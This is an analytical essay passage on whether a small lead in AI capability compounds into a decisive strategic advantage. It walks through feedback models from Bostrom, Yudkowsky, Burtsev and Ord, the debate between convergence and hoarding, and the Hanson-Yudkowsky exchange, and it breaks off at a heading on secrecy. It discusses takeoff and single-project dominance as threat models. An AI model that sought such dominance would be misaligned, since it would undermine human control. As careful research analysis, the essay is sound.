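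Those findings matter because luck accumulates too. An early windfall earns compound interest just as money earned through skill does, and a well-connected beginner can turn one good job into a better one. Keuschnigg and colleagues expected ability to level off because, in some theories of social inequality, background and cumulative advantage matter more than ability at the top. If those theories are right, the biggest winner after many rounds could be a slightly worse competitor that got lucky early.

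Evidence from neighbouring countries conflicts with the Swedish result. Using similar data from Finland, Terviö found in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) that average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. Of the top 1% of earners, 29% were in the highest of the test's nine score bands. Terviö and two colleagues later found the same pattern in Norway as well as Finland, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery in his first draft.

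Even the Swedish plateau wouldn't prove that extra ability stops raising income. The researchers measured the average ability of people at each income, not the average income of people at each level of ability. If luck produces most very high incomes, the richest people may be no cleverer than those just below them, even if greater ability would raise almost anyone's expected income. All three national data sets also cover only men, and each man has only one career in which his luck can even out.

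Intelligence also includes specific abilities that a single score doesn't capture. *More than general intelligence*, a study of two large American samples, found that specific abilities in youth, in addition to general intelligence (g), predicted later education, income and occupational status. An AI with a slight overall lead could likewise be worse than its rival at the skill a contest rewards.

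### When small edges stop adding up

Luck averages out only if errors are mostly independent. Copies of the same AI have the same training, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If 10,000 decisions come in groups of 100 that always succeed or fail together, they count as only 100 independent decisions. The better system's average lead stays the same, but its chance of being ahead drops from 98% to 58%. A correlation of 1% between every pair of decisions has about the same effect, and adding more decisions then helps very little.

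Some fields offer no edge to accumulate. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who think long-term political forecasting has almost no reliable clues for experts to learn from. Someone who is right 50% of the time on yes-or-no questions won't gain an edge by answering a million of them. Experience also doesn't help much in some jobs where people rarely find out whether they were right, as is often the case for intelligence analysts. A long operating life wouldn't fix this for an AI.

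Poker and war are more promising, because good moves reliably improve the chances of winning even though luck strongly affects the result. Some short-term political forecasting also leaves room for skill. Sotala describes a tournament in which the best forecasters had an error score of 0.25 after the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants and 0.5 for random guessing. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. He concludes that prediction has real limits, but that people aren't necessarily close to them.

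An edge may also disappear before it has time to matter. Suppose the better system has a 51% chance of winning each of 1,000 decisions, and its rival then becomes equally good. The first system has a 74% chance of being ahead at that point, but only a 58% chance after another 9,000 decisions, because its average lead of 20 wins is now small compared with the swings from luck. Reinvested gains last longer. If two funds start at the same size and one grows 1% faster for ten years, it will stay about 10% larger as long as both grow at the same rate afterwards.

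The gains from an edge can run out even if the edge lasts. Suppose a fund holds 1% of a market and grows 1% faster than the rest of the market each year. It will hold half the market after about 460 years and 99% after about 920, when there will be almost nothing left to win. If it had the same 1% advantage every week instead, it would hold half the market in about nine years.

Near-perfect play can hide a difference in skill when a contest allows draws. The Elo formula can be derived from a contest in which both players make a move each round until only one of them makes a good move and wins. A player who makes good moves 99% of the time wins this contest 67% of the time against one who makes them 98% of the time. If they play only one round, and it counts as a draw unless exactly one move is good, the better player's expected score is only 50.5%. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses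 will always draw, even if one is far more intelligent.

Finally, opponents can change how they play. In the contest between two gamblers with 50 units each, the weaker one has only a 12% chance of winning if they bet one unit at a time. This rises to 49% if the weaker gambler persuades the other to bet all 50 at once. Weaker competitors do best in a few large contests because luck has less chance to even out. They can also copy the leader's methods, join forces against it or refuse to play. A casino, for example, can ban a customer who has learned to beat it at blackjack.

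### Why a fixed edge doesn't imply a fast takeoff

None of the calculations above requires AI to improve, so an existing system could still accumulate an advantage this way if AI research stopped tomorrow. It might do so slowly, since a 1% yearly advantage takes about 70 years to make one fund twice the size of another.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues that even if AI progress eventually stops, it could stop well above human ability and have enormous consequences. But many of his examples compare machines with people, as in the match between Komodo and Carlsen. Two leading AI systems may be much closer in ability, so the better one would need to keep its edge for many rounds before it became decisive.

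IEET, a technology-ethics institute, published a related criticism in a commentary on Sotala's 2012 paper. Small speed advantages do accumulate, according to the commentary, but it describes their connection to an intelligence explosion as "a little sketchy". A faster mind can do more work without being any better at designing its successor. For its lead to grow, the leader would have to use its gains to speed up its AI research and benefit more from that research than its rivals do from theirs.

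## A lead in AI research makes itself grow

If a company uses its AI to do AI research, the next version may be better at research, and the version after that better still. People who expect a small lead to grow base that expectation on this loop.

Any AI company that uses its own models in research has some version of this loop, so the loop's existence is little evidence that a small lead will grow into a large one. The argument depends on how much each improvement adds to the next.

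### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky calls the crucial quantity the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI does some thinking, uses the results to get better algorithms or more computing power, and then thinks with those. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started at the University of Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows exponentially if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

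The doubling took that long only because a few of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If they had all emerged at once, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same average. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both how long each round takes and how much it adds.

For AI, Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. Returns below one produce an "intelligence fizzle". For example, if an AI's capability is the base-10 logarithm of the work that went into it, a million units of work give it a capability of 6. If it then adds 6 units of its own work, its capability rises to 6.000003, and further rounds add almost nothing. Returns slightly above one produce an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy. Returns well above one, combined with quick rounds, produce an explosion.

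Yudkowsky expects the explosion, mainly because of how human brains evolved. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He infers that the later improvements weren't enormously harder than the earlier ones. The pressure of natural selection on brains was fairly steady, and better brains didn't make the process any better at improving them. An AI that redesigned itself would face a similar rise in difficulty, but each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

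This is some evidence against the idea that every step up in intelligence must be exponentially harder than the last. But it rests on two intervals in the history of one lineage, and Yudkowsky accepts that what is hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers. The evidence also doesn't give a number for the returns an AI company could expect.

His second argument is about which improvements an AI would choose. An AI that multiplied its capability by 1.001 every hour would be about 6,300 times as capable after a year, far more than it would gain from a single investment that multiplied its capability by 100 over that year. He therefore expects a self-improving AI to start with its own software, which it can change quickly, and leave chip factories until later. The calculation works only if small gains remain available hour after hour, which the sceptics doubt.

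### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, divides the question into two parts:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As *Superintelligence 6* points out, the equation is true by definition, so any prediction has to come from assumptions about how the two quantities change.

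The effort comes from the AI itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. At first, nearly all of it comes from people. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the AI contributes more than everyone else combined. After that, each improvement to the AI substantially increases the effort available for improving it again. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI does all the work, its intelligence grows exponentially.

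In a second example, the outside effort is constant and the AI's capability doubles every 18 months. For constant effort to produce exponential growth, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. Bostrom supposes that it keeps falling in this way after the crossover. If c is the outside effort and I is the AI's intelligence, which also measures the AI's own effort, then

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

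The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, the next 4.7 and the one after that 2.7. Just before 18 months have passed, the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover, and at 18 months the equation gives infinite capability. Bostrom expects physical limits to end the process before then.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) instead assumes that recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Effort and resistance then grow together, so the rate of improvement settles at a constant and intelligence grows linearly. Benthall wrongly says that Bostrom doesn't mention rising recalcitrance. Bostrom says that recalcitrance may rise once developers have made the easiest improvements, and that a fast takeoff could still follow if effort grew quickly enough.

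Benthall also gives a reason to expect the rise. Intelligence depends heavily on prediction, and an AI can improve its predictions only by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, or getting better data. Accuracy can't exceed perfection, speed is limited by hardware, and new data has to come from the outside world. These limits rule out endless improvement through software changes alone. But the argument doesn't establish how far today's systems are from the limits, so there could still be room for a large explosion.

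Katja Grace objects in *Superintelligence 6* that the crossover may be a long way off. She imagines Google making its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of that time, and its next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. To reach the crossover, a project must supply most of what it needs for its own work, and few organisations come close to doing so.

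A commenter on the same post questions one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to fall. Bostrom suggests that an AI that had just reached human level could become much more capable within weeks by reading whole libraries, but the commenter replies that developers would probably have used such an easy gain already. This happened with language models, which developers trained on a large part of the internet long before the models could do skilled work.

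### Two projects with the same equation

Bostrom's equation describes a single AI, but a lead involves at least two. To see what feedback does to a lead, suppose that two projects work in complete isolation and follow the same rule:

dA/dt = A^k

Here A is capability and t is time, in arbitrary units. The exponent k, the feedback strength, is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when A rises by 1%. The leader starts at A = 1.1 and the follower at A = 1.0.

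When k is 0.5, the square root of capability rises by half a unit in each unit of time. By time 10, the follower's square root has risen from 1 to 6, so its capability is 36. The leader's has risen from 1.049 to 6.049, so its capability is 36.6. The lead has shrunk from 10% to less than 2%.

When k is 1, both projects grow exponentially at the same rate, and the leader stays exactly 10% ahead.

When k is 1.5, the value of 1 divided by the square root of capability falls by 0.5 in each unit of time. By time 1.8, this value has fallen from 1 to 0.1 for the follower, so its capability is 100. For the leader, it has fallen from 0.953 to 0.053, which gives a capability of about 350.

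| Feedback strength, k | Time | Follower | Leader | Lead as a ratio | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 | As below |
| 0.5 | 10 | 36.0 | 36.6 | 1.02 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 10 | 22,026 | 24,229 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 100 | 350 | 3.5 | 0.093 |

The lead in time stays the same in all three cases. Each project's pace depends only on its own capability, so the follower goes through every level exactly as the leader did, slightly later. With k at 1.5, the follower reaches a capability of 1.1 at time 0.093, and it reaches 350 later than the leader by the same amount.

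The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's changes because it equals the factor by which the leader has grown during that fixed delay. If the percentage growth rate is rising, this factor rises too. At time 1.9 the leader is about 200 times as capable as the follower, although its lead in time is the same as at the start. The dividing line is at k = 1 because the percentage growth rate is A^(k−1), which rises with capability when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1.

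If each project wins contests in proportion to its capability, the leader wins 52% of them at the start. Its share rises to 78% by time 1.8 if k is 1.5, but falls to 50.4% by time 10 if k is 0.5.

When feedback strength is only slightly above 1, the ratio widens very slowly. If k is 1.1, the ratio rises from 1.10 to only 1.16 while the follower's capability grows a hundredfold. If k is 1.5, it rises to 3.5 over the same growth. Evidence that AI research has passed the threshold is therefore not enough to show that a small lead will soon become a large one.

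Even with strong feedback, the project that starts ahead may not finish ahead. Suppose k is 1.5 but the follower has better methods, or more computing power, and improves 10% faster than the leader would at the same level of capability. The follower overtakes the leader at about time 0.93, when both have a capability of about 4.2, and then pulls away. Feedback would magnify the advantage of a better method as well as that of a head start. Yudkowsky similarly points out that a project that starts later can reach superintelligence before one on a slow path.

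### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what happens to a small advance in a research system where each discovery makes the next one harder. Suppose a laboratory unexpectedly becomes 1% more capable. Its AI is now a better researcher, which speeds up further work. The laboratory has also used up some of the easier discoveries, which slows further work down. Burtsev's "reproduction number" compares the two effects:

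R = recursive gain / rate at which research gets harder

If the 1% advance raises research productivity by 0.6% through better AI and lowers it by 0.4% because the remaining problems are harder, R, the ratio of the two effects, is 1.5. Small advances grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

The gain in this fraction includes only improvements that make it through the development process. An AI may suggest a thousand changes to the next model, but a change doesn't count if it fails testing or if nobody has the computing power to try it.

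Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, where a ratio between two capabilities becomes a difference. A small lead therefore behaves like any other small advance, and R above 1 means the same as k above 1 in the two-project example. The laboratory with an R of 1.5 has a feedback strength of 1.2, because a 1% improvement directly raises the pace by 1% and the two effects add a net 0.2%.

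Spending more on research makes progress faster, but in Burtsev's basic model it doesn't change R. A rich laboratory could improve very quickly with R below 1, while a laboratory with R just above 1 could improve at an ordinary pace. So a steep rise in benchmark scores isn't enough to show that small leads are growing.

To show how much R matters, Burtsev compared a case without feedback with four scenarios that differ only in the strength of the recursive gain. Capability starts at 0 and can't exceed 1, the limit of current research methods. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, is at 0.5, and superintelligence is at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure Burtsev based on expert surveys.

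| Scenario | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

These times are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has directly measured the feedback settings, such as the strength of the gain and the rate at which research gets harder, so Burtsev chose values that produce different kinds of behaviour. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the feedback is still too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger.

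Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader on the same path. In the rapid transition, the follower hasn't quite reached AGI when the leader becomes superintelligent. In the temporary takeoff, the follower has been past AGI for more than two years by then. Without feedback, the follower is at 0.799 on Burtsev's scale when the leader reaches 0.8.

Amplification ends in every scenario, because research gets harder without limit as capability approaches 1. In the weak scenario, R rises barely above 1 and drops back below it well before AGI, but superintelligence still arrives 71 years earlier than it would without feedback. Part of that gain comes from feedback without amplification, since superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier even in the smooth scenario, where R stays far below 1.

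Burtsev says a short period of amplification produces a lasting lead in capability, but that lead is relative to the path without feedback rather than to a rival. If a follower takes the same path as the leader, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises while R is above 1 and then falls, because the leader slows down first. To keep a large advantage, the leader would have to use it during the fast period or find a new research method that raises the limit. Such a method would increase R at once and could start another period of amplification.

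### Closed laboratories and an open ecosystem

Burtsev then models several laboratories that influence one another. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further progress there and 0.5 units at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain amplification alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But each unit leads to 1.2 units across the pair, so their combined progress speeds up.

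The gap between the two laboratories nearly closes by the second round. After one round, the laboratory that made the advance has 0.7 units and its rival has 0.5, a gap of 0.2. After two rounds, they have 0.74 and 0.70, so the gap has shrunk to 0.04 even though total progress has grown by 44%.

Burtsev compares three such networks. Among the closed laboratories, the leader's own number is exactly 1, the other two are below 1, and little passes between them. Their capabilities gradually diverge. AGI arrives after 10.4 years and superintelligence 6.1 years later. In the open ecosystem, every participant is below 1 on its own but gains a lot from the others. AGI arrives after 9.8 years and superintelligence only 2.8 years later, although the participants put in 20% less research effort. In the third network, competing international blocs put in 20% more effort but share less. They reach AGI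 after 9 years, the earliest of the three, and superintelligence about 4.4 years later.

Burtsev chose how much the participants learn from one another, so the comparison can't show that openness would be faster in practice. It does show that total effort doesn't reliably predict acceleration, and that acceleration can't reliably tell us whether the lead is growing.

### How long each round takes

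In the two-project equation with k at 1.5, the leader's capability becomes infinite at about time 1.91. This unrealistic result occurs because the equation feeds every tiny improvement back into research instantly. A real developer has to design, train, test and deploy a model before it can help with the next one.

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that it limits how explosive growth can be. If the cycle has a fixed length, a developer can complete only a finite number of cycles by any date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by then, however strong the feedback is, though it can still grow faster than any exponential.

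A fixed cycle also makes a lead widen later. Suppose the two projects keep a feedback strength of 1.5 but can use their improvements only once every 0.3 units of time. Each round adds 0.3 × A^1.5. At time 1.8, after six rounds, the follower has reached 9.6 and the leader 12.1, compared with 100 and 350 when improvements feed back instantly. The ratio between them is 1.26 instead of 3.5, and it doesn't pass 3.5 until the twelfth round, at time 3.6.

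Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. Each doubling of computing speed makes the researchers work twice as fast, so if the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the times shrank more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first, their total would have no limit and growth would never reach infinity.

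Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could shorten their cycles indefinitely. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but the gains from doing so would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same. Designing a better way to train a model can take months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades.

He therefore finds a four-stage explosion plausible. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then speeds up as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the cycle. When the cycle can't get any shorter, growth continues at a fast but steady exponential rate. Finally, capability levels off near some limit.

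Suppose a follower stays three months behind the leader throughout. While capability doubles once a year, the leader is 1.19 times as capable as the follower. If the pace rises to one doubling a month, the leader becomes eight times as capable. The ratio stays at eight while that pace holds, then shrinks towards 1 as both projects approach the limit. The ratio widens only while growth is accelerating, so its peak depends on how short the cycle can get.

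### From feedback to takeoff

The same feedback can thus make a takeoff fast and widen a lead. Bostrom compares two AI projects to cyclists riding up a steep hill, one behind the other. The distance between them grows when the first reaches the top and speeds down the other side. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover. He concludes that even a year-long takeoff could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

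Yudkowsky describes a more extreme case, in which an AI's abilities rise so sharply near the end that a seven-day lead becomes a technological gulf. Both examples require the leader to make enormous progress during the delay and the rival to stay on its own path until then, but neither requires the leader to gain any time on its rival.

A one-off increase in research speed can also turn a small lead into a large one, without a runaway loop. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and then got no faster, developers would still make a decade's progress every year. If the leader got this speedup six months before its rival, it would make five years' worth of progress at the old pace in that time, while the rival would make six months' worth.

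Without such a jump, the capability ratio between two isolated projects shrinks when the feedback strength, k, is below 1. The absolute gap can still grow. With k at 0.5, it rises from 0.1 to 0.6 by time 10. The leader's remaining edge can still accumulate, though more and more slowly.

All these results for isolated projects assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Yudkowsky shows how much this matters with two examples. The ancestors of humans pulled far ahead of those of chimpanzees because genes that improved one lineage's brains didn't pass to the other. The country with the most advanced technology hasn't pulled away from the rest of the world in the same way, because its discoveries soon spread to other countries.

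## The view that rivals catch up

AI companies read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire one another's staff, so part of what a leader discovers helps its rivals. Diminishing returns can help a follower too, because the leader runs out of easy improvements first.

### A leader against a $1,000 budget

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare two developers of language models. The leader multiplies its training budget by 3.57 every year. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 on each new model and never raises that figure. Both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 calculations, and the loss each can reach depends on its computing power C:

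loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computing can bring the loss below 1.7, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss is avoidable, and it falls by 30% each time C rises tenfold. Each developer starts with an avoidable loss of 0.85 and a total loss of 2.55.

The meek developer still improves, because a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. Together these multiply its effective computing power by 3.92 a year. The leader gets the same benefits on top of its rising budget, so its effective computing power grows 14-fold a year. After t years, the gap between them is

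gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The leader pulls ahead at first, but it soon has little avoidable loss left, while the follower still has plenty. The gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 in year 10 and 0.01 in year 20.

By year 20 the leader would be spending about $110 trillion on a model, roughly the world economy's yearly output, so the last figure isn't a forecast. But Gundlach and colleagues find that the curve changes little if the leader's spending stops growing after five years. The timing is less certain, because with the flatter scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, the gap would take nine or ten years to peak.

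The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the follower gets every improvement in algorithms, whoever discovers it. If the follower got only the better hardware, the gap would peak at 0.55 in year 6 and would still be 0.30 in year 20. Diminishing returns would eventually close the gap, but far too slowly to help a rival.

In this model, people who only want to use AI catch up faster than people who train it. On the slowest estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. When running costs fall tenfold, a customer can afford a model ten times larger, trained with about 100 times the computing power. The customer's gap closes once they can afford to run the best model in the world, provided its owner will sell access.

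### Smaller gaps that still decide contests

Benchmark evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price. On MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions, the gap was widest in 2023–24 and then narrowed quickly, which fits their prediction for users.

The evidence on training is weaker. The researchers had no good figures for training budgets, so they used a rough substitute, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). By that measure the gap seemed to be constant or growing, but they call the data inconclusive. For models with 7 billion parameters, their equations predict that the gap will peak around 2027, so a gap that was still growing in 2025 fits convergence and permanent divergence equally well. *AI*, a January 2026 research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes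 the price data as suggestive but sparse. It also notes that benchmarks have a maximum score, so models can converge on a test without becoming equally capable.

A small gap in loss can also matter more than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to see to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which of two models predicts it better. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which comes to 13 when the gap peaks, 30 in year 10 and 220 in year 20. They treat the rising number as a sign that the models are becoming indistinguishable. But 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, and a model in use processes billions of tokens, so even the gap in year 20 could add up to a large difference.

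The result also depends on how we measure the lead. The table uses the same equations. For the last column, we assume that two models compete in the kind of contest on which the Elo formula is based, and that each makes rare mistakes in proportion to its avoidable loss.

| Year | Leader's budget | Gap in loss | Lead in time | Leader's share of contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 2.8 years | 64% |
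| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 9.3 years | 88% |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 18.6 years | 98% |

The follower needs almost twice as long as the leader to reach any given level, so the lead in time grows by about 11 months every year. The leader wins a growing share of contests because its avoidable loss shrinks faster than the follower's. By year 20 both have very little avoidable loss, but the leader has about one fiftieth as much as the follower.

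Nobody knows whether mistakes in real contests follow avoidable loss so closely. Gundlach and colleagues themselves make an exception for adversarial settings. They point out that a tiny difference in speed can decide a race, and that a competitor can look for situations its opponent doesn't know how to handle. They cite research on board games suggesting that a player with exponentially growing computing power might keep extending its lead, and other research suggesting that returns diminish again as players approach perfect play.

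They are also unsure whether their model applies to AI systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. The 1.7 floor applies to predicting human text and doesn't limit a system's ability to find a proof that no human has written, as OpenAI's agents did for Navier–Stokes. Companies' systems may therefore become similarly good at imitating people while still differing widely in what they can discover.

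### Hoarded ideas and a public pool

A leader could slow its rivals by keeping its better algorithms secret. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used this possibility to argue against the claim that one project could pull away only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined.

In Kokotajlo's model, each project finds ideas at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Each can use its own hoard and everything in the public pool. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 ideas, the leader has hoarded another 100, and its nearest rival has hoarded 10. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and the rival 1,010, even if the rest of the world finds far more than the leader each year. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the leader's hoard will grow faster than its rival's.

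Kokotajlo thought a project could keep this up for years. Ideas escape through leaks, spies and products that rivals can copy. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, since people would still be working in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, but still took four more years to build its own. A leader also might not need to sell its discoveries. When he wrote, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit, but its parent company kept funding it.

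He later concluded in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his original argument "was wrong" because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time. If research speeds up thirtyfold, a project that stays one year ahead has the equivalent of the thirty-year lead in his historical comparison, but it has to hoard thirty times as many ideas to stay that year ahead.

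Kokotajlo compares two isolated projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In this analogy, public research that both projects can use is a strong wind behind both cars. If the wind provides 90% of the leader's acceleration, the distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

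Suppose the leader has 200 ideas and the follower has 100. The follower's total doubles every year, so the follower is one year behind. Each project's own research adds ideas in proportion to the number it already has, while public research adds the same number to both. The table shows the results when the follower reaches 1,000 ideas, about 3.3 years later.

| Share of the follower's new ideas that come from its own research | Leader's ideas | Lead in ideas | Lead as a ratio | Lead in time |
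|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 12 months |
| 50% | 1,316 | 316 | 1.32 | 4.8 months |
| 30% | 1,200 | 200 | 1.20 | 3.1 months |
| 10% | 1,126 | 126 | 1.13 | 2.1 months |

When the projects share nothing, the lead in time stays constant, as in the two-project equation. The more they share, the faster it shrinks. In every row, the leader's lead in ideas is larger than it was at the start, but both projects are now adding ideas so quickly that the follower needs less time to make up the difference. Burtsev's two connected laboratories nearly closed their gap for a similar reason. Strong feedback could still widen the ratio between two projects that share some of their research, so the outcome depends on whether feedback or sharing has the stronger effect.

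Kokotajlo lists several ways the lead might grow instead. A leader can lobby for regulations that make it harder for competitors to enter the market. Its reputation attracts talented staff and investors, and its users supply it with data. He says these effects would have to be very strong to overcome the automatic shrinkage. But he thinks that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive strategic advantage.

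A commenter on the review asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". If it does, the shrinking lead in time matters less, but growth from 100 ideas to 126 is still far less than the thirtyfold increase Kokotajlo originally needed.

### The cost of growing alone

A project that keeps its discoveries to itself also gives up the money it could make by selling them. Suppose the leader has a research budget of $10 billion a year from investors, while a rival sells everything it develops and doubles its research budget each year from $2.5 billion. Their budgets are equal after two years, and after five the rival's is eight times as large. The leader might get far enough ahead in the first two years, but after that the rival outspends it by more each year.

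Another reason trade makes unusually fast growth hard to sustain is that the other side gains too. Suppose a company has 1% of the world's wealth and splits the gains from every trade equally with everyone else. The first trades could double its wealth while making the rest of the world only 1% richer. But as its share approaches half, its growth slows to the same rate as everyone else's, so it can never pass half by trading on these terms. The fast-growing economies of East Asia slowed in a similar way once they caught up with richer countries.

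This argument is strongest against a project that refuses to trade. A leader could sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. It could also insist on more than half of the gains from trade. If it took three quarters of them, its share of the world's wealth would rise towards three quarters. Customers might accept those terms if nobody else sold anything comparable, but a rival with a nearly equal product could offer them a better deal.

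A government could avoid the funding problem by taxing an economy that was growing because of public AI research and spending the money on a secret project. The project's budget would then grow with the economy. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and critic of the original essay, agrees that a major country could plausibly pull far enough ahead to dominate but doubts that a company could.

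### Thousands of small insights

Even a rich leader can pull away only if it can make most of the important discoveries itself, which Robin Hanson considers unlikely. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange on this subject that he and Yudkowsky began in blog posts in late 2008. Hanson starts with an imaginary company called UberTool, which invents tools that help it invent better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret until it is so productive that it can take over most industries.

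Hanson thinks the closest real case is Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who realised in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without becoming dominant. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. He says useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

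Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Better software made Engelbart's team only slightly faster at writing the next version, whereas an AI that improved its own intelligence would be improving the researcher itself. This is a fair objection to using Engelbart as a test case, but it doesn't address Hanson's point about small insights, because a fast researcher working alone must still find them all.

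Hanson separates an AI's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small pieces that developers can add or replace. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share standards that let them exchange it, the whole industry might grow very quickly without anyone getting far ahead. He thinks one project could get far ahead only if architecture mattered a great deal and the project had a rapid series of powerful insights. He says that even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness, making it about a million times as effective, would be "nowhere near enough".

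Hanson also argues that leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's products make competitors more equal, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices makes them less equal. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every alternative. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributes mainly to information leaking more easily. That history favours his view, but it includes only a few transitions, and AI companies can choose to share less than farmers did.

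Hanson returned to the argument in *How Different AGI Software*, after AI had made rapid progress at the board game Go. He accepts that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a large improvement to one product. But a country depends on so many products that no single innovation matters as much, and it would suffer badly if it closed its borders to new ideas. He expects the development of an AI with broadly human abilities to be spread over many teams, because the range of skills it would need is closer to a country's than to a single product's. He says data showing unusually large and general advances in some kinds of AI software could change his mind.

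A commenter on the post gives some evidence from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The winning program gained about 400 Elo points in a year. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added between 25 and 35, and many added less. This fits Hanson's description of innovation, although Arimaa is as narrow as Go. The example also shows that a single program can benefit from many small improvements, which a leader could make in-house if it had enough AI researchers.

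Yudkowsky's main reply, in Hanson and Yudkowsky, is that AIs with different designs would store what they learned in incompatible forms. Even if two of them had both learned what an apple was, neither could use the other's concept. Relearning something would usually be easier than importing it. If so, projects couldn't trade small pieces of knowledge as Hanson expects.

So far, AI systems have been more compatible than that. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, points out that developers routinely reuse what one neural network has learned in another system. They can also combine two image generators built from the same original model by averaging their internal values, though a commenter objects that this may work only for image generators. Both methods also require access to the other model's internals, so this compatibility supports Hanson's view only as long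 as leading developers release their models.

Yudkowsky adds that competition between AI companies would keep any one AI from getting far ahead of the others, but it wouldn't stop all of them from getting far ahead of humans.

### Secrecy when AI does the research

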